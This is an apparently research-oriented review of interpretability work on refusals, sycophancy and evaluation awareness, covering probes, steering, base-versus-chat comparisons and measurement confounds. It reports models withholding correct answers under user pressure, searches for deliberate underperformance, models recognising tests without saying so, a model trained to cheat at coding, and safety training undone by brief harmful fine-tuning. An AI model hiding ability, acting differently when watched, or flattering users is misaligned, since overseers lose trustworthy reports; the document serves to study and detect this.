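Linear probes distinguished sentences committing the model to the user's answer from those committing it to the correct one, with a balanced accuracy of 74% to 85% across four small reasoning models. For the strongest commitments, the probes outperformed classifiers that used only the text. The lean towards the user's answer developed during the reasoning and was not determined by the prompt alone. In the tsunami example, the model knew the correct answer and for a while represented it as the likelier one, but by the end it no longer represented it that way.

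*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) tracked models' preference between the correct answer and the user's answer, layer by layer, after the models had read the user's wrong opinion. The models did not form a strong preference for the correct answer at any layer. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the preference began to shift at around layer 19. If this readout is right, the models knew the correct answer but were not suppressing a strong preference for it.

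In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) challenged correct answers over eight rounds without giving new evidence. When Qwen3-32B first switched to a wrong answer, its written reasoning still reached the right one in about half of cases on two multiple-choice datasets. For example, after being asked "Are you sure?", it reasoned that tonsil tissue lies between two folds in the throat, which was option C, but then answered D.

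Immediately after the reasoning in such cases, the correct letter was the most probable next token 84% of the time, with an average probability of 0.82. A letter that probable should rarely lose if the researchers measured exactly where the model wrote its answer, so the measurement may come from a slightly different context. Still, the reasoning is direct evidence that the model had reached the right answer in the same turn. With reasoning switched off, the share of first switches that kept a correct conclusion fell to between 13% and 15%, and the model gave in more often. The gap between what a model has worked out and what it says may therefore occur mostly in models that reason separately before they answer.

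*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that sycophantic models usually give too much weight to a claim in the prompt, as part of a generally useful ability to take in new information, rather than hide an answer they know. In four recent GPT and Claude models, a false claim changed answers far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. It also made little difference whether the models believed that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. A model withholding the right answer to please the user should have given it when only the grader would see it.

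That is good evidence against deliberate flattery, although a habit of agreeing could persist without an audience. The researchers also found that removing a small set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. If both behaviours depend on the same weights, steering a model until it drops the user's answer may only make it more resistant to correction, without revealing an answer it was withholding.

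Probes for sycophancy may also detect more than one thing. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained separate probes for giving in to the user on facts and on opinions. In Gemma 3 12B, each probe worked well on the other kind, ranking 87% to 91% of pairs correctly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were only 61% and 70%. These probes read activations at the end of the reply, so they could also have detected what the model had just written.

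*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses training pairs in which the user's pressure and the assistant's agreement stay the same and only the truth of the user's claim differs. The pairs include only facts that a model judges correctly, because a model that agrees with a falsehood may otherwise not know it is false. A probe trained on these pairs has to use something the model knows about the claim, but it would show only that the model represents the claim as false, not that the model was inclined to correct the user.

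### A search for hidden ability in Claude Opus 4.6

If refusal training suppresses an ability, weakening the refusal signal should raise a model's test scores. Anthropic tried this on Claude Opus 4.6, using two tasks from LAB-Bench, a multiple-choice benchmark of practical biology. One tests whether a model understands laboratory protocols, and the other tests whether it can plan steps in molecular cloning. Anthropic subtracted refusal vectors from the model's activations as it answered. In a separate test, it subtracted vectors for awareness of being tested, in case the model was underperforming on purpose. Neither change significantly affected either score, so Anthropic found no hidden ability.

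This null result is useful but narrow. Like Llama in the experiments by Epifantsev and colleagues, Opus 4.6 may have had little refusal to remove on a multiple-choice test. The intervention was also mild. It was limited to a tenth of the typical activation size in the middle layer because stronger steering began to produce odd outputs. It would help to know whether the same subtraction turns the model's ordinary refusals into answers, because the unchanged biology scores mean much less if it doesn't.

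Anthropic did find withheld ability elsewhere, using a simpler method. On three tests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, later versions of Opus 4.6 scored lower because they often refused. A version without the harmlessness training did not refuse and scored highly. The comparison shows that refusals made the measured ability too low, but because the models were trained differently, it cannot show whether the refusing version represented the answers while it refused.

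## Whether the internal tendency is older than the refusal training

The version of Opus 4.6 without harmlessness training showed how much ability refusals can hide, but it was still an assistant. Comparing a chat model with its base model goes back further, to before the model learned to act as an assistant. Many accounts of refusal rest on the assumption that training changes the model only superficially, so that it still tends to do what the base model would have done. If so, an internal tendency to answer would predate refusal training, which would only have hidden it.

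This view draws heavily on the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 after turning a base model into a good assistant with only 1,000 examples. They suggested that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it which format to use when interacting with users. That a model also keeps its old inclinations is a separate claim, with much weaker evidence.

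### Comparing the models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested the hypothesis by running base models on their chat models' replies. The chat model first answers a query, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the base model receives the query and the chat model's reply up to that point, and ranks candidates for the next token. The position is "unshifted" if the base model ranks the chat model's token first, "marginal" if second or third, and "shifted" if lower.

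Across 1,000 queries to Llama 2 7B, 77.7% of the chat model's tokens were unshifted, meaning the base model also ranked them first, and 92.2% were in the base model's top three. Two other pairs of models gave similar results. The shifted tokens mostly concerned style and safety, such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry", and they became rarer as a reply went on. In a reply about a dog breed, most of the factual words, including the answer "Chihuahua", were unshifted. The base model could produce the answer once given the opening "Thank you for asking! The".

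These percentages can understate the change, because the base model is always given the chat model's text up to the token being compared. Suppose a chat model writes a 50-token refusal in which only the first token is shifted. The other 98% of the tokens are not shifted, but the base model might never have started a refusal if it had been generating the text itself.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), a later study by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The base and trained models' predictions were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions under one training method and more than 98% under another. But when the researchers inserted a small number of the base model's token choices into the trained model's solutions, accuracy fell to the base model's level. Supervised fine-tuning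 changed many more positions, so how few positions change depends on the kind of training. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also suggests that changes to reasoning may be less superficial than the earlier comparisons implied.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made the hypothesis more precise. They define a task's complexity, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with access to the model's weights. If a short program is enough, the model already contains most of what the task requires. They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, and programs as small as 151 kilobytes achieved strong performance on some of these tasks. Reaching a base model's best score sometimes took a program of megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training cut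 that length by several orders of magnitude.

This is good evidence that much of the ability comes from pretraining. We can infer little from it about the model's inclination, since a short training program could presumably teach a base model to refuse as easily as to answer.

### The first few tokens of a refusal

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared base and chat models on harmful text instead of the chat model's own replies. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5. At each position in an answer, they gave both models the request and the preceding part of the answer, then used KL divergence to measure how much the chat model's next-token predictions differed from the base model's. For Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much larger at the first few tokens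 than later in the answer, where the chat model predicted the harmful text much as the base model did.

The base models could also continue a refusal. Llama 2's base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but to 2.1% when the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". In Gemma, the same opening cut the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Conversely, when the researchers started the chat models' replies with enough of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%. This kind of safety training seems to have mainly changed whether a model starts to refuse.

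Qi and colleagues suggest that training does little to teach models to refuse after the first few tokens. People rarely write examples in which an assistant starts a harmful answer and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so training rarely penalizes what would follow one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds the mathematical explanation that the text so far strongly constrains later tokens, so they contribute only small gradients and training mostly adjusts the early tokens.

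Newer methods can produce deeper changes. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used preference training in stages and measured how strongly it suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 9.0, compared with 3.3 after standard preference training. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports that their divergence from the base model stays high throughout replies to safety prompts but is low on general prompts. Shallow refusal therefore seems to result from particular training methods, and findings from Llama 2 may not hold for models trained with these newer methods.

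Shallow changes in output can also coexist with a deeper internal assessment. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that mark the start of an assistant's turn into the middle of replies. Activations at those tokens separated harmful from harmless content more clearly the further the reply had gone. Ordinary tokens in the reply gave a much weaker signal. The chat model may therefore still have a usable assessment of harm after its output has stopped reflecting one.

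*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) looked for the base model's preferences in the chat model's predictions by counting tokens to which the base model gave a higher probability than the chat model did. In the first three positions, there were 45 such tokens in harmful contexts and 30 in benign ones, which the paper takes as a sign of incomplete training. But probabilities add up to one, so any change in a model's predictions must leave some tokens more probable under the base model. Most of the counted tokens were also formatting and punctuation, which don't look much like a suppressed answer.

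### Reverting under further training

If refusal training changes a model only superficially, a little more training should undo it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2's chat model on 100 harmful examples, and after six updates its rate of harmful replies had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that such reversals show "elasticity", a tendency for models to return to their pretraining behaviour under further fine-tuning. They expect this because pretraining uses far more data than alignment does. They trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe replies and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe replies lost their safety faster at first, and then the decline slowed. The effect was stronger in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

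They also saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained them on one another's replies. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's replies gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also use different replies as targets, so the earlier checkpoints' replies may have been easier to predict.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an explanation that doesn't require a pull towards pretraining. They split the effect of fine-tuning into a driving force, which depends on the new data, and a rebound force, which depends on the model's current behaviour. In a simplified case where training on one token doesn't affect others,

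rebound = −*pA* + (1 − *p*)*B*,

where *p* is the probability of a safe reply, and *A* and *B* measure how concentrated the model's predictions are within safe and unsafe replies. Suppose *A* and *B* are both 0.5. If *p* is 0.9, the rebound is −0.4, which pushes towards unsafe replies. If *p* is 0.1, it is +0.4, which pushes towards safe ones. The rebound therefore opposes whichever behaviour currently dominates. More repetitive safe replies, with *A* at 0.8, would strengthen the push away from safety at *p* = 0.9 to −0.67.

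Their experiments fit this account. Models trained to refuse with a fixed template lost their safety faster than models trained on varied refusals, even when the later training data had nothing to do with safety. Models that had learned broadly harmful behaviour also lost most of it after a few steps of benign training. Elasticity could explain that too, since the base models hadn't behaved harmfully.

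Elasticity doesn't explain the traces that safety training leaves after it is reversed. Huang and colleagues trained models to be safe, reversed the training until their safety scores roughly matched the starting level, and then trained them to be safe again. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the models relearned. The experiments used little data and couldn't measure the two forces directly, but they make it doubtful that removing refusals recovers the original model, even if the model behaves like it again.

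### Refusals in base models

The thin-layer picture also assumes that the base model would have answered. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) tested this with 100 harmful requests on three base models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests.

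In Qwen and Gemma, removing the refusal direction from the base model nearly eliminated its refusals, and the chat model's direction worked as well as the base model's own. Post-training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that these base models already had. The LLaMA 1 base model, however, kept refusing even with the direction removed. Its refusals were short and blunt, often stating that it did not understand or could not help.

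The training data of a recent base model may already contain refusals, so a base model does not always show what a model was like before refusal training. ChatGPT's replies have circulated on the web since late 2022, and developers filter pretraining data or add synthetic text. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes pretraining data that deliberately includes dialogues in which an assistant declines harmful requests. Huang and colleagues left Qwen3-8B-Base out of their safety tests because its released version already incorporates safety alignment.

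Contamination is a less likely explanation for LLaMA 1, whose web data predates ChatGPT. A follow-up in the post's comments found that Pythia 12B, an older research model, also refused 13% of harmful requests. It refused all of them when given a system prompt describing a helpful and polite assistant, though often by claiming it couldn't do what was asked. One commenter suggested that a base model would expect a "henchman" to be less scrupulous than an "assistant". If so, the base model may have no single default response, because its response depends on the character the prompt sets up.

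Other base models refuse much less. *How I Aligned Your Model* found rates near zero. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found a rate of 21% in Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested whether refusal directions from related models work in Llama's chat version. The table shows how often the chat version refused after they ablated each direction on harmful requests or added it on harmless ones.

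| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after ablation | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |
| Another fine-tuned version of the base model | 36% | 98% |
| The chat model itself | 1% | 100% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the chat model, so post-training appears to have created a new refusal mechanism. But ablating that direction in the base model only reduced refusals from 21% to 17%, so it may be a poor estimate of whatever made the base model refuse. The direction from the other fine-tuned version worked fairly well on the chat model, although that version was not a step in making the chat model. Perhaps the base model's structure influences where post-training puts refusal, or the two sets of training data were similar.

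The sequence is clearer in OLMo, a family of open models with public checkpoints from each stage of training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found little refusal and no effective refusal direction in the base model. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all the harmful prompts and had an effective refusal direction that closely resembled the final model's. Refusal can therefore come almost entirely from refusal training in one model family, even if it partly predates that training in another.

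Representations of facts seem to survive post-training better. Du and colleagues trained probes on Llama's base model to distinguish true from false statements, then applied them to the chat model. On six datasets, these probes came within four percentage points of the accuracy of probes trained on the chat model. Copying activations for a fact from the base model into the chat model nearly always changed the chat model's judgement as expected, while copying in the other direction often failed. The chat model had kept the base model's representations and added new ones. A censored model may well have learned a fact it withholds before it was trained to withhold it, but this doesn't show that its inclination to state the fact is equally old.

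### Assessments that appear after post-training

Post-training can also change how a model assesses a request before it replies. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model on a message from a user whose pain is gone after taking Tylenol. The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is standard, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose. The paper applies the Jacobian lens partway through the message, at the word "is" in "all my pain is gone".

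| Dose | Lens on the chat model | Lens on the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mg | "safely", "safe", "maximum" | "pain", "now", "feels" |
| 8,000 mg | "unsafe", "dangerous", "WARNING" | "pain", "now", "feels" |

In one test, users mentioned a bereavement in nine prompts asking for practical help, such as with preserving a late relative's letters. Both models wrote sympathetic replies, and words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked at the top of the lens while they wrote. While the models were still processing the user's message, these words tended to rank much higher in the chat model than in the base model. Nine prompts are too few to show how general this is, although prompts about other hazards gave the same pattern.

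The base model eventually wrote similar replies, so post-training may have moved these reactions earlier rather than created them. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a chat model no longer needs to predict the user's next word, which frees its activations during the user's message to represent the assistant's reactions. The base model might also represent the overdose in a form that the lens can't detect.

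An assessment that appears before the reply didn't necessarily exist before the training that shaped the reply. Zhao and colleagues measure the model's assessment of harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction. Post-training may have shaped both that assessment and the refusal, even when the two conflict.

Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model whose training history they knew. Other researchers had fine-tuned it on documents about cheating at coding tasks, rewarded it on tasks where it learned to cheat, and then given it safety training that only partly removed the resulting misbehaviour. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" as the model began its reply. These words were essentially absent from a version without any of this training. They appeared after the document fine-tuning, strengthened with the coding rewards, and weakened after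 safety training. Fine-tuning had therefore introduced them, but someone who saw only the final model might take them for an original tendency that safety training had failed to remove.

The unvoiced "BUT" in Sonnet 4.5 also seems to come largely from training, because it was much weaker in the base model. The preferences behind it may also come from training, since the base model showed little lean towards the chat model's preferred tasks in the coin-toss test. Base models already continue the text in front of them, as the experiments with refusal openings show. If pressure to stay consistent with the opening kept Sonnet 4.5 arguing for the option it ranked lower, then the older tendency prevailed and the objection would be the newer one, which is the reverse of the thin-layer picture.

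Refusals may also involve two trained tendencies. Lin and colleagues note that a base model given a question often repeats it, invents further questions or adds background instead of answering. Post-training teaches the model to answer most requests and refuse some, so an internal tendency to answer a request the model refuses could come from the same training as the refusal rather than from the base model.

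Researchers could find out when a particular tendency arose by repeating the same intervention on every checkpoint from the base model onwards, as the OLMo comparison did for refusal. If strengthening the representation already made the base model more likely to answer, the tendency would predate post-training. If the effect first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, the tendency to answer would be about as new as the refusal it opposes.

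## Telling a real conflict from an artefact of measurement

Repeating an intervention across checkpoints shows when a tendency arose, but only if the representation is labelled correctly. A label can be wrong for reasons unrelated to refusal. For example, the probe may have learned the layout of the prompts. It makes sense to run the easy checks first, because a reading that fails on new topics or tracks formatting isn't worth testing with an intervention.

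### Information that a model holds but may not use

A flexible enough probe can learn almost any labels, including meaningless ones. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), which studied probes for grammar. In a control task, each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by learning them itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, gives the resulting measure:

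selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

Suppose a complex probe scores 97% on the real labels and 90% on random labels, while a simple probe scores 95% and 70%. The simple probe is slightly less accurate, but its selectivity is 25 points instead of 7, so it is better evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that when identifying parts of speech, simple linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

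*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects to using control tasks for this. A control task gives a word the same label every time, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. This makes it quite unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb.

Even a highly selective probe can't show that the model uses the information, as with the secret number in Gemma 2 9B, so showing this requires an intervention.

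### Testing on new requests and topics

A probe withdrawn in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* shows how such a measurement can go wrong. The paper tested whether four models still represented the harm in requests after they were disguised, for example by replacing Latin letters with Cyrillic lookalikes. It fitted a harm direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in plain form, then applied it to the disguised versions. The direction separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all four models.

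The direction had partly learned to recognise individual requests. If a model can decode a disguised request, its activations resemble those for the plain version, so a direction that has memorised which plain requests were harmful will also separate the harmful disguised requests from the harmless ones. When the researchers fitted the direction on some requests and tested it on others, it ranked only 62% to 81% of random pairs correctly, worse than on new plain requests in the same model.

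The researchers' shuffled-label test did not detect the problem. A control task might have detected it by giving each request one random label, shared by its plain and disguised versions, because a direction that distinguishes individual requests could predict those labels across both versions too. The researchers also acknowledge that they never intervened on the direction. Even a successful transfer would therefore have been only correlational evidence.

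Testing a direction on new requests may not be enough if they cover the same topics. A direction built from some questions about weapons and tested on others could track weapons vocabulary. A stricter test would use new topics, for instance by building the direction from questions about weapons and fraud and testing it on questions about drugs.

Researchers also need separate requests for choosing layers and thresholds. Arditi and colleagues had 160 combinations of layer and token position to choose from in Llama-3 8B. If each had an independent 5% chance of showing a spurious effect, about eight would do so, and the chance of at least one would be

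1 − 0.95¹⁶⁰ ≈ 99.97%.

Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real chance is lower, but the best layer from such a search still tends to look better than it is. Arditi and colleagues addressed this by testing their chosen direction on new instructions. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* acknowledges that it selected every layer and threshold on the same 200 requests it used for its results.

### Prompt format and other confounds

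Some of the clearest evidence on formatting comes from research on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers often train a probe to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests, but the two kinds of prompt differ in layout as well as purpose. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested probes on Llama-3.1-8B with prompts that varied layout and purpose independently. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as an evaluation.

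| Prompts | Usual training | Training with format and purpose mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test items | 0% | 100% |
| User requests | 0% | 0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe detected almost nothing but benchmark layout. Rewriting user requests in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on it. The second probe did much better, but its test prompts came from the same four collections as its training prompts. It may have learned to recognise those collections, for example by the style of the model that did the rewriting.

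Refusal research can easily have the same problem. If researchers trained a probe on open questions that Llama refused and multiple-choice questions that it answered, the probe could score perfectly by detecting the answer options. Epifantsev and colleagues avoided this by taking their refusal direction from a separate dataset.

A probe direction can change with the wording of the prompts even when their layout stays the same. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) took identical tasks and paired six ways of presenting them as an evaluation with six ways of presenting them as real use. For each of the 36 pairings, Noël computed a difference-in-means direction, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal. Directions from the same pairing but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairings had an average similarity of 0.37.

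Changing the contrasting prompts was enough to reverse a conclusion about model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between size and the probe's score was 0.94 with one combination of prompts and −0.82 with another. Noël also varied choices that published methods often leave unstated, such as which layers to include. Those choices accounted for 27.5% of the variation in scores, about ten times the share due to differences between the models. The models were small, but the correlation also changed sign in the Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families. A study that reports stronger internal conflict in larger models would therefore need to try several sets of contrasting prompts.

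Other confounds need their own controls. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, harmful requests averaged 86 characters and harmless ones 74, and ranking by length alone ordered 65% of pairs correctly. The researchers also applied a probe for harmful content to 15 encodings, and it passed a shuffled-label test on 14. They then compared its scores with those on encodings the model couldn't decode, where any signal must come from something other than the content. The probe passed this stricter test on only two encodings.

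*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to control for position. Its probes predicted which states from a chain of thought would lead to success when researchers copied them elsewhere. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the success labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on them. The real probes ranked pairs more accurately than the control probes, by an average of 28 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and 26 in Qwen2.5-7B. A study of refusals could similarly shuffle labels among requests with the same topic, length and format.

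### Random baselines

Interventions also need baselines, because random changes to a model can have a sizeable effect. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons whose activity changed when the reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote that it was being tested. Holding 30,000 of these neurons at their usual level lowered a probe's score for evaluation awareness by 1.98 before the model had written any reasoning. Doing the same to 30,000 random neurons from the same layers lowered it by 1.07, more than half as much.

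The effect on the model's writing was much more specific to the selected neurons. Fixing 5,000 of them nearly eliminated statements about being tested, while fixing random neurons had little effect. So the selected neurons seem to contribute to those statements, but the fall in the probe's score looks much less impressive compared with the baseline.

A random direction can also be too weak a baseline. Activations vary far more along some directions than others, and a random direction usually captures little of that variation, so ablating it removes little. A direction that separates two unrelated subjects, such as cooking and travel, would be a stronger baseline because it carries information the model may use. Noël found that a direction built to contain no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial part of published probe scores, because the test prompts differed so much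 on the surface.

### Interventions in both directions

Suppose a model refuses a question and a lens shows an answer in its middle layers. To test for a conflict, researchers need to change the representation of the answer as well as the refusal direction. The three possible explanations predict different results, at least if the changes are moderate.

| Change to the answer's representation | It opposes the refusal | It is present but unused | It was not active before the change |
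|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen it | Refusal less likely | No change | Refusal less likely |
| Weaken it | Refusal more likely | No change | No change |

Weakening a representation is a more informative test than strengthening it, because weakening can have the predicted effect only if the representation was already influencing that reply. Strengthening may create a tendency to answer that wasn't there before, so it can't establish a conflict on its own.

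The effect of weakening may be hard to see if the model already refuses almost every time. If the log-odds of refusal rise from 2 to 3, the probability of refusal rises from 88% to 95%, but if they rise from 7 to 8, it only rises from 99.91% to 99.97%, which a count of refusals would miss. Researchers should therefore measure log-odds as well as count refusals.

Compensation can also hide an effect. Suppose one component adds 4 to the score of the token that opens a refusal, and a later component adds 3 whenever the earlier one is missing. Removing the earlier component then lowers the score by only 1. Researchers can estimate its normal contribution by repeating the ablation while holding the later components' outputs at their original values. The score then falls by 4. This second run is somewhat artificial, because it combines an altered activation with outputs that the model computed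 from the original one.

Prakash and colleagues found backup features in Llama, and the model's tendency to answer may have backups too. If researchers weaken that tendency and another component restores it, the conflict will seem not to exist. A single ablation with no effect is therefore weak evidence against a conflict, and ablating several candidate components together would help.

An intervention may also change more than its target. When Feng and colleagues suppressed the evaluation-awareness neurons, QwQ-32B refused less often. But the neurons' outputs also lay partly along the refusal direction, and preserving that part restored about half of the lost refusals while mentions of testing stayed rare. The loss of those mentions explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals. The drop therefore doesn't show that the model had been refusing because it believed it was being tested.

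*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem with proposed features. Changing one feature often affects several behaviours, the effect can vary between similar prompts, and different features may seem to explain the same behaviour. The paper cites a refusal feature found in chat data that didn't carry over to ordinary web text. To show that a supposed conflict is specific, researchers should check that weakening the answer's representation leaves refusals of unrelated questions unchanged.

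### Agreement between methods

Epifantsev and colleagues combined a tuned lens, a refusal direction and head ablation partly because of Devbunova's finding that format alone can drive a probe's output. Combining methods is sensible, but their agreement is useful only if they would fail for different reasons. A linear probe and a difference-in-means direction built from the same prompts share all the confounds in those prompts, so agreement between them adds little.

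*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer tool whose findings particularly need checking by other methods. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from it. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that the description is true. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the tool to find cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They checked their findings with other interpretability methods and by varying the prompts, which is especially useful because it doesn't depend on reading activations.

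The triangle problem in which Opus 4.6 kept writing 48 is better evidence of a real conflict than most cases, because there was a record of the mislabelled reward outside the model.

### Asking the model

Internal methods require substantial resources and access to the model's activations, so they should outperform simply asking the model, but they don't always. For example, Qwen3-32B graded its own censored replies more accurately than a probe did, provided the prompt presented the replies as another model's.

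Models can also predict their own refusals fairly well. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested four models on 300 requests about sensitive topics, each in several wordings. Each model predicted whether it would refuse a request, then received the same request in a new conversation.

| Model | All requests | Usually answered (20–40% refused) | Usually refused (60–80% refused) |
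|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% |

The predictions were much less accurate for requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because no fixed prediction can match behaviour that varies. But the models were often confident in their wrong predictions, and GPT-5.2 reported the highest possible confidence for about 80% of its errors.

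Gondil separates a model's ability to tell the two kinds of request apart from its bias towards predicting refusal. The first measure is

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted. The false-alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it predicted a refusal. The function *z* converts each rate into a position on a normal curve. Llama scored 3.29, slightly higher than Sonnet 4.5's 3.25, despite being much less accurate overall. Its scores imply that it predicted about 99% of its refusals but also predicted refusal for about 22% of the requests it answered. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures are roughly 90% and 3%.

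The refusals that Sonnet 4.5 didn't predict would be a reasonable place to look for conflict, though an unexpected refusal may mean only that the request was borderline. A correct prediction doesn't show that the model examined its own internal state, because it could have relied on general knowledge of what chat models refuse. Asking another model to make the same predictions would help to distinguish self-examination from general knowledge.

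Asking a model directly can reveal more than it mentions unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, but mentioned being evaluated without prompting only 2.3% of the time. The corresponding figures for Opus 4.5 were 12.5% and 11.0%. The question may have prompted the recognition, so the answers don't show what Opus 4.6 represented during the original task.

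### Cases with a known answer

For most refusals, nobody knows whether there was a conflict, so a detector's output can't be checked. One solution is to build a model organism, which is a model trained to have a particular hidden property. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about models that add a section sign to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training taught it to keep the sign but stop mentioning evaluation in its reasoning. The sign then served as a label for whether the model believed it was being tested when it wrote each reply.

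The organism seems to add the sign in response to the idea of evaluation. When the system prompt identified it as one of the invented models, it added the sign to 5% of its replies on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. When the prompt also described the interaction as an evaluation, it added the sign to 94%. The researchers then tested ten probes, 22 Jacobian lens readouts, and activation oracles on activations from before the sign appeared. None consistently beat chance.

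The label may partly explain this failure. The organism marked 99.7% of general-knowledge questions from MMLU but few harmful requests, so the sign could largely reflect whether the organism recognised an exam-style question. The researchers also built every detector on the original Qwen model, and fine-tuning may have changed the representations the detectors were built to find. Even so, the cues were fairly obvious, and a detector that works only before fine-tuning would be of little use for studying trained refusals.

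Success on a planted case can mislead too. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models, each to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also trained 96 "student" models on the outputs of models that already had a quirk.

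The quirks were much easier to find after some kinds of training than others. An automated investigator using activation oracles found the right quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models, but only 16.3% in the students. It also did poorly, at 10.8%, when the researchers had built the quirk into OLMo's normal preference training instead of adding it afterwards. Real refusal training is closer to the OLMo case, since developers usually mix it with the rest of post-training. A method that finds refusals planted by a short extra round of fine-tuning might therefore miss ordinary ones.

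These models had only about a billion parameters, and the oracles read activations from prompts unrelated to the quirk. Reading activations during a refusal should be easier, but the large differences between training methods are a good reason to test conflict detectors on model organisms made in several ways.

Researchers could teach a model an invented fact and then train it to refuse questions about that fact. They would know that the model had learned the fact and that the refusal came from training, but they would still need an intervention to find out whether the fact was active during a refusal and made the model less likely to refuse.

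### When conflicts are rare

Even when a detector passes these tests, most of the replies it flags can be false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 replies involve a real conflict, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest, it will flag 90 replies correctly and 495 wrongly.

| | Real conflict | No conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 100 | 9,900 |
| Flagged | 90 | 495 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 |

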